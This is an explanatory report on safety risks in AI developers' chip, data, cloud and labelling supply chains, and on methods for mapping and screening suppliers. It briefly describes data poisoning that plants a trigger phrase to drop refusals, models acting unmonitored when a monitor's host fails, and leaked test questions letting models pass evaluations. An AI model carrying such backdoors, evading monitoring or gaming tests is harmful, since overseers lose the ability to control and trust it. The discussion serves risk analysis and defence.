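# Locating safety risk in the chip, data and cloud supply chains of AI developers

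## What is the AI supply chain, and which of its risks are safety risks?

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that supply the products and services used to build and run AI systems. Its largest buyers are AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers buy chips or rent computers that contain them, license text and pay people to label it, build on software that others wrote, and sometimes ask outsiders to test their models. A fault at any of these suppliers can reach the finished model. Many such faults only cost money. A supply chain risk is safety-relevant if the supplier's failure could make an AI system behave harmfully, make it easier to misuse, or make it harder to monitor and correct.

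Writers differ on what the AI supply chain includes. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, includes raw materials and manufacturing capacity, and warns that a very broad definition dilutes priorities while a narrow one misses risks. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, map organisations and the links between them, and leave mapping the chips and datasets themselves to others. Organisations are the more practical unit for deciding which suppliers to examine, because an organisation can answer questions and sign a contract.

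### From chip design to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, illustrates the supply chain. NVIDIA designed the chips used to train it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the training run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training). NVIDIA does not run its own chip factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates its designs, building up the circuits on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, in South Korea, makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips fast enough to keep a processor supplied with data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called packaging.

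A cloud provider installs thousands of these units in data centres and rents out the computing power. Microsoft has long done this for OpenAI. When OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.2, it said its large-scale training relied on Microsoft's Azure data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. The technology site Wccftech reproduced the statement.

Developers seldom say which data suppliers they used for a given model, so the companies named here for the data steps are examples and may not have contributed to Astra. For collection, Reddit agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI use its users' posts. For labelling, Scale AI is one of the companies that organise people to write sample answers, rank a model's outputs or mark harmful text. OpenAI does the training itself. It tests its models in-house and also allows some outside testing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025.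 At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that customers could use the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's own programming interface and two cloud services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock.

A supplier here is any organisation whose product or service another organisation in the network uses. Upstream means closer to the origin of an input, and downstream means closer to the final user. A supplier's tier is the number of steps between it and a particular buyer. If OpenAI rents an Azure data centre, Microsoft is its first-tier supplier. NVIDIA, which sells to Microsoft, is in the second tier, TSMC is in the third, and ASML, the Dutch company that sells TSMC its machines for printing circuits, is in the fourth.

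The word "chain" is a simplification. Microsoft is upstream of OpenAI when it hosts a training run and downstream when it sells access to the finished model. Cen and colleagues also point to loops, such as when user data flow back to improve the model those users were querying. Within a loop, the terms "upstream" and "downstream" mean little. The links also change over time. In 2023, Cobbe, Veale and Singh wrote in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that OpenAI used Azure exclusively and sold its commercial services only there, but three years later Amazon sells access to OpenAI's flagship model.

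### Three ways a supplier can fail

A supply chain can fail because supply stops, what the supplier delivers is corrupt, or secrets leak. Security engineers call these failures of availability, integrity and confidentiality. Whether a failure bears on safety depends on its effect on an AI system, and its financial cost is a poor guide to that effect.

A chip shortage that delays a training run by three months may lose the developer customers and revenue, but it makes no running model more dangerous. An outage that takes down monitoring, by contrast, can be a safety risk. Suppose a developer runs a model on one provider's servers and its monitor (a second program that reads the model's actions and blocks harmful ones) on another's. If the monitor's provider fails and the model keeps running, the model acts unmonitored. Engineers can largely remove this risk by making the model halt whenever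 the monitor doesn't respond, which reduces the outage to a commercial loss. A chip shortage can also become a safety risk, because safety testing needs the same chips as training. PC Gamer reports that a big chunk of Astra's computing apparently went into "safety and alignment", and a developer short of chips might cut such work first.

Corruption ranges from careless errors to sabotage. If a labelling company enters wrong totals for ten thousand receipts, a model trained on them will read receipts badly. Customers will notice the errors in ordinary use and complain, and the developer will pay to have the work redone. In data poisoning, someone plants training examples that teach the model a harmful or hidden behaviour, such as dropping its refusals whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Unlike the receipt errors, this behaviour may go unnoticed until somebody types the phrase.

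Attackers can corrupt software too. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence institute, describes the 2025 "Shai-Hulud" attack, in which attackers tampered with a handful of widely used software packages and reached up to 25,000 projects through routine updates. The loss was presumably commercial for most of those projects, but it could have been a safety matter if an AI developer's monitoring system had included one of the packages.

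Some leaks do only commercial damage, such as when a cloud provider's employee tells a competitor a developer's launch date or negotiated discount. Theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is also a safety risk. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Leaks from an outside tester can affect safety too, because if its test questions end up in training data, a model may pass the test without having the property the test was meant to measure.

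### Why concentration is not the same as risk

Much writing on AI supply chains starts from concentration, the degree to which a few suppliers provide most of an input. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If supplier *i* has market share *sᵢ*, then

HHI = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *sₙ*²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 1, ten equal suppliers score 0.1, and a market of many small firms scores close to 0. Economists often enter the shares as percentages, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this scale to score each layer of the industry and finds that concentration rises further up the supply chain. Cloud services and model usage score below 1,800, the threshold above which US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated, while advanced packaging scores 8,100 and the most advanced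 circuit-printing machines score 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that the upstream layers are chokepoints and "a strategic vulnerability for the whole AI economy".

The scores are useful, but that conclusion needs premises which the index does not contain. A market share carries no information about how often a supplier fails, how soon another could take over, or what would happen to AI systems in the meantime. A rough formula for the expected harm from one supplier over a year puts the missing terms in:

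expected harm = *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the supplier fails during the year, *r* is the fraction of the harm that switching to other suppliers would avert (the supplier's substitutability), and *H* is the harm if nobody steps in.

Two hypothetical suppliers each have a 2 per cent chance of failing. The first is the only maker of a machine that chip factories need, so its market has an HHI of 1. If it stops production, new data centres open a year late. The financial *H* is very large, but the safety *H* is close to zero unless the delay leads developers to skimp on testing. The second is one of fifty data-labelling companies of equal size, so its market has an HHI of 0.02. It fails by passing on poisoned data that end up in a widely used model. Anyone who ranks suppliers by market concentration will study the machine maker first and may never reach the labelling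 company.

The same example shows a limit of substitutability. Another labelling company could take over the contract within weeks, but that would not undo the effect of the poisoned examples on a model that had already learned from them. Similarly, a new cloud provider cannot retrieve stolen weights. Substitutes help when supply stops, but for corruption and leaks *r* is often near zero, however many competitors there are. Limiting the harm then depends on preventing the failure or noticing it early.

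Concentration still matters because it tends to lower *r* and raise *H*. When there are few suppliers, buyers have few alternatives, and one fault reaches many of them at once. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service that performs poorly on some demographic groups. Every application built on the service inherits the flaw. They also list signs that a supplier is central to a particular chain: it performs a function the product cannot do without, provides a step on which later steps depend, or appears at several points in the chain. These signs are more directly relevant to *r* and *H* than market share is.

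Estimating the chance of failure requires evidence other than market shares, and some of that evidence is political. For example, RUSI's commentary mentions the trouble carmakers had in 2025, when China put export controls on chips from Nexperia after the Dutch government moved to take control of the company's European facility.

### When each firm answers only for its own component

Even a buyer who knows all this needs somebody upstream who can explain what went wrong and is obliged to do so. Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains weaken this accountability. They start from the old "many hands" problem, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In an AI supply chain, the contributors are different organisations, each of which controls its own component and offers it to the others as a service. A company generally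 knows which firms it deals with directly, and perhaps which firms those deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues call the point past which it cannot see the "accountability horizon".

Judging a system's risk requires knowing both how its makers built it and how its users employ it, and in many chains nobody knows both. Checking each part separately does not solve this problem, because different firms evaluate their components against different threats, and statistical guarantees that hold for the parts may not hold for the whole. Providers' contracts make the problem worse, since they commonly disclaim liability for what happens through the use of the service.

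Their argument is conceptual and legal, and mostly about companies that buy AI services. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022; final version 2023) is the main source of evidence on how people inside the chain think. It reports interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but nearly always placed responsibility for dealing with it elsewhere in the chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had written it, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

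Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each engineer can use a part without knowing how it works inside. Modularity is good engineering, but it also gives people a reason not to look inside the parts they use. Widder and Nafus interviewed a small sample, recruited partly through their own contacts, before ChatGPT was released. The interviews show that the attitude exists at several points in the chain, but not how often it lets a dangerous fault through.

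Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that let other industries isolate a failure and correct it. A carmaker can trace a bad bolt to a batch, but an AI developer often cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a dataset, partly because different inputs can produce the same output.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may not learn of a risk. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not know of it themselves, or it may arise only when their components interact. The monitoring outage described earlier is an example of the third. The cloud provider is responsible for its uptime, the monitor's maker for the monitor's accuracy, and the developer for the model. Unless a contract assigns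 that responsibility, nobody is responsible for what the model does while the monitor is unreachable. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems right in principle, but it requires knowing who supplied what.

### Harm to workers and the environment

Some frameworks count harm to workers and the environment among the harms of a supply chain, as well as faulty models. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) discusses the Kenyan workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT and reportedly earned less than $2 an hour. OpenAI replied in part that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor, which managed the workers' pay and mental health. Widder and Wong propose regulating such work with laws like those that already bar goods made with forced labour. Hopkins and colleagues include environmental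 effects among the harms.

These are harms whatever happens to the model, and they call for remedies in labour and environmental law. They are also safety risks only where they change how an AI system behaves or how well people can control it. Bad working conditions could do that, because a labeller worn down by hours of violent text may mark items wrongly, and a filter trained on those labels may let through what it should block. A data centre that draws water from a dry region harms the people who live there but doesn't change how the model it hosts behaves.

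## How can the chain be mapped, and what do the maps show?

AI developers seldom publish lists of their suppliers, so researchers have to piece the whole chain together from public sources. They map it as a network in which each organisation is a point and each business relationship between two organisations is a link. Cen and colleagues built a network that runs from chipmakers to government customers. Some of its clearest results reflect how they searched as much as the industry itself.

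### From web searches to a network

The search begins with 36 "seed" organisations that Cen and colleagues class as major model providers. They include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, small firms such as LightOn, and the chip designer NVIDIA. For each seed and each month since November 2022, a program runs eight Google searches. Each search combines the seed's name with words about either partnerships and agreements or deals, investments and licensing. Two searches cover the whole web and return up to 15 results each. The other six cover only TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance and return up to five each, so one seed can yield at most 60 pages a month.

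The program downloads every page it can open, so it misses those behind a paywall or login. A language model then reads each page twice and lists each pair of organisations the page describes as related, with the supporting passage. It also labels each relationship by type, status (established, proposed or ended), part of the industry and direction. The type closest to an ordinary supply link is "provision", in which one organisation supplies goods, services or access to another.

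Many of the resulting rows are repeats or irrelevant to a supply map. Cen and colleagues discard rows about individual people, competition, public statements and ended relationships, as well as rows with no clear direction. That leaves 100,079 rows and 15,406 names. They then merge different names for one company, so DeepMind and Alphabet both become Google, and drop every organisation that appears in fewer than three rows. If several articles in one month report the same type of relationship between the same two organisations, Cen and colleagues count it once. The final network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

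A link in this count is one relationship in one month. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months, so it accounts for at least 48 links.

Cen and colleagues checked five fields in 50 randomly chosen rows against the source: the article's title, the two names, the type of relationship and its status. Forty-five rows were right on every field. One listed an investment as proposed when it had already happened. The reviewer could not check the other four because the source page had disappeared, had changed or was in Russian. None of the 46 rows with a readable source was invented, but with so small a sample, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The check did not cover the direction of the links, which matters for any claim about who is upstream of whom.

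A larger limitation is that the check started from links already in the map, so it could find wrong links but not missing ones. A map with only a tenth of the industry's real relationships would pass if that tenth was accurate. One could test for missing links by taking an independent list of real contracts, such as an official register of government cloud purchases, and counting how many appear in the map.

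The map probably misses many links. About 80 per cent of the links it includes rest on a single document, and when a search finds most items only once, a wider search would usually find many more. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk from an earlier stage of the project, Cen (2025) said that confidentiality clauses hide many relationships and that a company's press release may differ from its filing with the US securities regulator. Her team deliberately uses public data to find out what outsiders can and cannot learn.

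### Measuring concentration and position

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, describes one market at a time. Suppose three cloud companies each have a third of the market. Then

HHI = (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

If all three cloud companies buy their chips from the same chipmaker, the HHI one tier up is 1, and a halt at the chipmaker affects all three. A developer that rents from one of them may then gain little by switching to another. The cloud market's HHI is 0.33 whether the companies share a chipmaker or each use a different one, so the developer needs a map of both tiers to discover the shared supplier.

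The index is often easier to interpret as its reciprocal, 1/HHI, which is the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same score. In the cloud example, that number is three.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one participant out of many has everything. It equals the average gap between the shares of two participants picked at random, divided by twice the average share. The three cloud companies have equal shares, so their Gini is 0. If a thousand resellers with almost no sales joined the market, the Gini would rise to nearly 1, while the HHI would stay at about 0.33. The Gini is therefore sensitive to the presence of many tiny participants, while the HHI mostly reflects the largest ones.

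Neither number identifies which organisation matters. The simplest way to rank organisations is by how many links each has. Another is by betweenness, the share of the shortest routes between other organisations that pass through a given one. If a chipmaker sells to a cloud provider, which sells to a developer, the cloud provider lies on the only route from the chipmaker to the developer. The chipmaker is at the start of that route, so its betweenness is 0 even if the other two could not do without it.

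SpringRank estimates how far upstream an organisation is. It treats each link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier exactly one step above its customer, and it looks for the positions that strain the springs least. In symbols, it chooses a score *s* for every organisation so as to minimise the sum, over all links from a supplier *i* to a customer *j*, of

(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ* − 1)²

In the chain of three firms, the scores are one step apart, with the chipmaker at the top. The method can also handle loops. If two firms sell equally to each other, the two springs pull in opposite directions and the firms get the same score.

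### Which suppliers stand out

Cen and colleagues calculated concentration for all established links between companies, then for only those that concern hardware, models or data.

| Links that concern | Companies | HHI | 1/HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 | 0.881 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 | 0.873 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 | 0.764 |
| Anything | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 | 0.835 |

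Hardware is the most concentrated of the three and data the least, on both measures. Akimitsu also found more concentration further upstream, but these levels are far below his score of 0.81 for advanced packaging on the same scale. By the US agencies' threshold of 0.18, a hardware market with a score of 0.054 would be very competitive.

The discrepancy arises because these scores use shares of published links, while Akimitsu used market shares. The calculation appears to credit the companies at both ends of each link, so customers have shares too. A monopolist that sold to 100 customers would hold only half of the total, and the HHI would be about 0.25 instead of 1. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show higher concentration. Their scores are useful for comparing parts of the map with each other, but not with an antitrust threshold.

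They also report that concentration has risen over time. Two of their measures, the Gini and the share of links held by the top tenth of organisations, support this, since both rose after falling in 2023. But 1/HHI also rose, so concentration as measured by the HHI fell. Both trends can occur together because newcomers with one or two links each raise the Gini, as the thousand resellers did, while reducing the leaders' shares.

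Google has the most links, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also has the highest betweenness, about 0.16, so roughly one in six of the shortest routes between other organisations passes through it. TSMC, which fabricates NVIDIA's chips, is not in the top 15 by number of links, whether the count includes all the main types of business relationship or only provision. Even among links that concern semiconductors, TSMC ranks fourth, behind Intel.

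SpringRank produces a very different ranking. For provision, TSMC comes first, with a score of 1.60, and buyers such as Uber and the US government rank lowest. TSMC deals with a limited number of chip designers, but their products reach almost everyone else in the network. A ranking by number of links favours companies that deal with many others, so anyone using it to choose suppliers for closer study can miss a company on which all of those others depend.

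SpringRank measures a supplier's position in the chain but does not measure whether another company could replace it. Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN rank just below TSMC. Groq designs chips, and the other three run data centres or rent out computing power. All four have competitors, so a customer could probably replace any of them far more easily than it could replace TSMC. The ranking also leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 links. ASML, which sells TSMC its circuit-printing machines, is not among the top six, although it is one tier further upstream than TSMC. A specialist that sells to three or four customers and issues few press releases could easily fall below the cut-off.

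Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints by sorting the organisations into clusters that share many partners and counting each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. In the hardware network, NVIDIA has 165 such partners and AMD has 48. TSMC has 27, one fewer than OpenAI, which buys chips. This measure identifies companies that connect different parts of the industry and whose failure would be felt widely, but companies with many partners still score higher on it. A company that is a chokepoint in the stricter sense, because few others can perform its step, may have hardly any partners.

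### What follows from counting published deals

All 15 organisations with the most links are among the 36 seeds, as are all 15 in the ranking for provision alone. Every search contained the name of a seed, so most pages it returned would mention one. The ranking therefore cannot show whether these companies dominate the industry or appear often only because the searches named them. TSMC, for example, would presumably have more links if the search had started from chipmakers. By contrast, none of the six organisations with the highest SpringRank scores for provision is a seed.

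The same objection applies to Cen and colleagues' argument about coverage. They note that the figure of 27.6 for models is lower than the number of seeds, and take this as a sign that the model supply chain is concentrated and that their coverage of it is fairly good. But a search that names the same 36 organisations every month will tend to give those organisations most of the links, whether or not the industry is concentrated. Cen and colleagues do warn that the choice of seeds skews all their rankings.

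The seed list may also distort SpringRank. A search for NVIDIA will find articles about what TSMC sells to NVIDIA, but it will find what TSMC buys from ASML or chemical companies only if those articles mention it. Each missing purchase removes a spring that would have pulled TSMC downstream, so suppliers outside the seed list may look further upstream than they are. The error is probably harmless for TSMC, which really is far upstream, but it could be substantial for a company that rents out computing power.

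The most important gap for safety is in the data network. None of its ten best-connected organisations is a labelling company. They include Snowflake and Databricks, which mainly help businesses store and analyse their own records. The low HHI of 0.026 is therefore weak evidence of how many companies label training examples for AI developers, or how many developers use the same one. The search terms contribute to the problem because they concern deals and partnerships, and business news rarely covers contracts to write test questions or filter violent text.

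Counting links also ignores their size. Corning's multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Amazon with optical fibre and cable counts as one link in the month it was announced, and so does the use of IBM's models by Three.ws, a platform for 3D AI agents. Sizes would be hard to include using the same sources, because press reports often disagree about them. In February 2026, one article described an NVIDIA investment in OpenAI of up to $100 billion, while another published the same day put the likely figure at about $20 billion.

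The map records each relationship as it stood on the day of the article, and old links remain unless somebody filters them out by date. For example, the part of the map that shows who uses OpenAI's models lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, and also lists OpenAI as serving its models on Google Cloud. Both may have been true when the articles appeared, but not at the same time.

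Finally, a path through the map is not always a route by which harm could spread. Cen and colleagues trace data links outwards from Scale AI, a labelling company in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025. One path runs from Scale AI to Meta and on to TechCrunch. Scale AI labelled training data for Meta, but the "data" that Meta supplied to TechCrunch was an answer to a journalist's question about how it trains its models. A reviewer would mark both links as correct because they match their sources, yet no fault in Scale AI's labels could reach TechCrunch this way. The map helps readers find relationships, and each link leads to the article behind it, but a person has to read the article to judge whether the relationship could spread harm.

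### Maps of models and datasets

Another kind of map, the "ecosystem graph", connects models, datasets, tasks and organisations in one network. Cen and colleagues credit Bommasani and colleagues with introducing it in 2023. Such a graph can show that several developers trained on the same dataset, even if they never dealt with one another. An investigator needs this information after discovering that someone has poisoned the dataset. The first graphs were small, covering a preliminary set of 128 models.

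In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine learning models. Anyone who publishes a model there can tag it with the name of the model it derives from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. Most derived models are either fine-tuned versions, which a developer has trained further for some purpose, or compressed copies. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. Eighteen of them descend directly from IBM's model, and only two of those have descendants of their own. Some trees on the platform are nearly 40 generations deep.

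If a researcher found a hidden behaviour in Granite 3.1, they could use the tree to find 146 other models to test. An organisation-level map could not identify these models, because most of those who adapt a public model never sign a contract with its maker.

The trees also show that information is lost between parent models and the models derived from them. Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a document that describes its uses and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence also changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually from a restrictive one to a permissive one. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes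 the model on to include the terms. When models derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often one of two standard licences with no such conditions. Someone who uses a model several generations down may therefore not know what its first developer warned against.

These trees have gaps too. They contain only the relationships that publishers chose to log. Different sizes of the same model often count as unrelated, as Laufer and colleagues show with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. If both versions were trained on the same poisoned data, both could behave badly, but the trees would show no connection. Most importantly, the trees leave out closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are not public. For those models, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses.

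### Bills of materials and developers' disclosures

A bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a product. For an AI system, it would list the models, datasets and software packages, with the version and supplier of each. Its main use is to find affected components quickly. After the "Shai-Hulud" attack on software packages, a company with such lists could search them for the affected versions instead of inspecting its systems one by one.

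Software engineers already use bills of materials, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. These fields are hard to fill in. If a company builds a product on a model it rents from OpenAI, its bill has one line for that model. The datasets and labelling companies behind the model belong on OpenAI's bill, which the company does not have.

Services are also hard to record in a bill of materials, which was designed for files that a company possesses. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) propose a taxonomy that helps an organisation inventory everything its AI systems rely on, including data, pre-trained models, agents and outside services. They intend it for people without much AI expertise who run critical systems in fields such as healthcare, food supply or transport. Such an inventory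 would include a monitoring service that runs on someone else's servers, which a list of installed packages could miss.

Even a complete bill of materials covers only one buyer. If ten developers filter their training data with the same package, each bill will list the package, but none will show that the other nine developers depend on it too. Someone would have to collect and compare the bills to find the shared dependency, and companies may be reluctant to hand over what amounts to a list of places to attack.

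Developers' voluntary disclosures are a partial substitute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index published by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern upstream resources, and twelve of these cover how companies acquire data. For each method, such as licensing data or paying people to produce it, the company should name its five main sources. Further indicators cover, for instance, the instructions that data workers received. Nine cover computing, including hardware and energy use.

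Full answers would fill in much of what the press-based map leaves out, but few companies give them. The average score was just over 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about their training data, the computing used in training, how people use the finished models, and what effects that use has. A labelling contract is therefore likely to be missing from both the business news and the developer's own reports.

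The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, says that the new edition raised the bar for several indicators. The set of companies also changed. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, which came third, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it had used to train its model, and in 2025 it did not. IBM's score suggests that the low scores elsewhere are mostly a matter of choice. Wan and colleagues similarly think that companies' scores reflect the priority each one gives to transparency, and they don't expect the market to improve transparency in many of the weakest areas.

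### Removing one firm at a time

All of these maps record who is connected to whom. Economists who study whole countries also calculate what would happen if one firm disappeared. Diem and colleagues developed such a measure in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021), published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022.

The general method needs a network in which each link carries an amount, namely how much one firm buys from another. Each firm also needs a rule that turns its inputs into output. The researcher deletes one firm and uses the rules to work out how far its customers' output falls, then does the same for the customers' customers. The deleted firm's suppliers lose orders, so the calculation can spread upstream as well. It continues until the numbers settle. If total output was *Y* at the start and is *Y₋ᵢ* after the loss of firm *i*, then

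loss from firm *i* = (*Y* − *Y₋ᵢ*) / *Y*

If one of the three cloud companies closes and the others are already full, a third of the computing they deliver is lost. If the others each have 20 per cent spare capacity, they can take over some of the work, and the loss falls to a fifth. If the chipmaker that supplies all three is removed instead, nothing is lost on the first day, because the chips in the data centres keep working. After a year, the loss could be large, because the companies have been unable to expand or to replace broken chips. The HHI for chips is 1 on both dates, so it doesn't capture how long customers can hold out, as firm removal does.

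The rules for how a failure spreads matter as much as the network of suppliers. A developer that gets a quarter of its computing from a second cloud company loses about a quarter of its output if that company fails. If the second company also hosts the only copy of a program that the developer needs for every request, the developer loses all of its output, even though its invoice would look much the same.

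Few researchers have the data to map supply chains firm by firm. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) reports that exact networks of firms, drawn from tax or payment records, exist for only a very few countries. Elsewhere, economists have used flows between whole industries, which reveal nothing about individual firms. The study tried phone data instead and found that the network of communication between firms closely resembled known production networks. It says this network could be used to identify the firms that pose the greatest risk to the economy. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) infers the links between firms from figures for whole sectors.

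AI would be a difficult case even with good national records. The companies behind a single AI chip are spread over several countries, so no one country's tax office has all the invoices. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no value-added tax, which generates invoice-level records in many other countries. Estimates from sector figures would not help much either, because they describe typical firms, and the question is whether TSMC can be treated as one. The calculation would also require data that companies tend to keep private, such as which inputs each firm cannot do without, how large its stocks are, and how much spare capacity its other suppliers have.

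Even if somebody obtained all of it, the result would measure lost output, which can be a misleading guide to safety. In the earlier example of a monitor whose cloud provider fails, the calculation would show a total loss if the model halted, although nothing unsafe had happened, and no loss if the model carried on unmonitored.

Poisoned data raise the same difficulty, because the harm comes from a labelling company that stays in business. A safety version of the method would have to leave the firm in place, mark its product as corrupt and follow that product into every model that used it. It would also need a measure other than output, perhaps the number of requests the affected models handle before anyone notices. Researchers would need to know which labelled examples went into which model, but training data are among the things developers disclose least.

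## How can a coarse screen pick out the suppliers to study closely?

A detailed study of one supplier can take weeks of interviews, site visits and technical tests, and a large buyer has too many suppliers to study them all that way. In 2022, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for finance asked about 1,600 banks, insurers and other financial firms which companies supplied their information technology. The *ESAs Report on the landscape of ICT third-party providers in the EU* (2023) puts the total at about 15,000 direct suppliers, or 20,000 including their subcontractors.

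Investigators usually start with a coarse screen, a few quick questions about every supplier, and then study only the flagged suppliers in detail. Missing a risky supplier is usually a more serious error than flagging a safe one, because the detailed study will clear the safe supplier but nobody will look again at the one that was missed.

Environmental analysts, EU financial supervisors and the OECD have each developed a two-stage method. How much of each method applies to AI safety depends mainly on what its screen measures.

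### Estimating a whole supply chain from national accounts

Life-cycle assessment estimates the environmental effects of a product, from raw materials to disposal. To find the emissions behind a server, an analyst could collect data from the factory that assembles it, then from that factory's suppliers, then from theirs. This approach, called process analysis, can be accurate for each factory, but the analyst has to stop somewhere, and the emissions left out beyond that point are called the truncation error.

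Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004) observe in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* that analysts typically have no scientific basis for deciding where to stop tracing a supply chain. Process analysis alone can hardly provide one, because analysts can't know that a distant factory's emissions are negligible without estimating them.

Input-output analysis provides a rough estimate for the whole economy at once. Statistical offices publish tables of how much each industry buys from every other industry. From such a table, an analyst calculates a matrix *A*, whose entry *aᵢⱼ* is the value of industry *i*'s products that industry *j* uses up to make one dollar of output. Let *y* be what final customers buy from each industry and *x* what each industry must produce in total. Production has to cover both the industries' own needs and the customers' purchases,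 so *x* = *Ax* + *y*. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *y*

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per dollar, and adding up, gives the total emissions.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, energy and equipment, with these needs:

| Input used per $1 of output | Energy industry | Equipment industry |
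|---|---|---|
| Energy | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Equipment | $0.10 | $0.40 |

A customer orders $90 million of servers from the equipment industry. In millions of dollars, the two industries must then produce

*x₁* = 0.2*x₁* + 0.3*x₂*

*x₂* = 0.1*x₁* + 0.4*x₂* + 90

The solution is *x₁* = 60 and *x₂* = 160, so the order requires $60 million of energy and $160 million of equipment, including equipment used to make other equipment. If the energy industry emits 2 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar and the equipment industry 0.25 kg, the order causes 120,000 + 40,000 = 160,000 tonnes of emissions.

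The inverse matrix can also be written as a series, (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ = *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, in which each term adds one more tier of suppliers. In the example, the tiers contribute as follows:

| Tier | Emissions (thousand tonnes) | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The server maker itself | 22.5 | 14% |
| First-tier suppliers | 63.0 | 53% |
| Second-tier suppliers | 36.7 | 76% |
| Third-tier suppliers | 18.9 | 88% |
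| All further tiers | 19.0 | 100% |

An analyst who studied only the server maker and its direct suppliers would miss 47 per cent of the emissions.

Tracing only the first few tiers of a supply chain can work just as badly in real economies. Lenzen, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, used Australian data to test how much of a product's energy use an analyst finds by following its supply chain to the second tier, which means evaluating about 10,000 input chains. For almost every industry, the analyst would find between 50 and 80 per cent. Electricity generation was the exception, because checking about 100 direct inputs was enough.

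Structural path analysis breaks the total down into individual chains of purchases, so that the analyst can see which ones matter. In the example, the largest is the energy that the server maker buys directly, at 90 × 0.3 × 2 = 54 thousand tonnes. The server maker's own emissions are second, at 22.5 thousand tonnes, and the energy that its equipment suppliers buy is third, at 90 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 2 = 21.6 thousand tonnes. These three paths make up 61 per cent of the total, although the number of paths is infinite. An analyst who stopped at direct suppliers would count the equipment suppliers' own emissions, which are 9 thousand tonnes, but miss the third path, which lies in the second tier and is more than twice as large.

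The analyst then collects process data for the largest paths and keeps the estimates for the rest, a combination called a hybrid life-cycle assessment. If the server maker's contracts show that it buys mostly hydropower, and the true figure for its energy is 10 thousand tonnes instead of the estimated 54, the total falls from 160 to 116.

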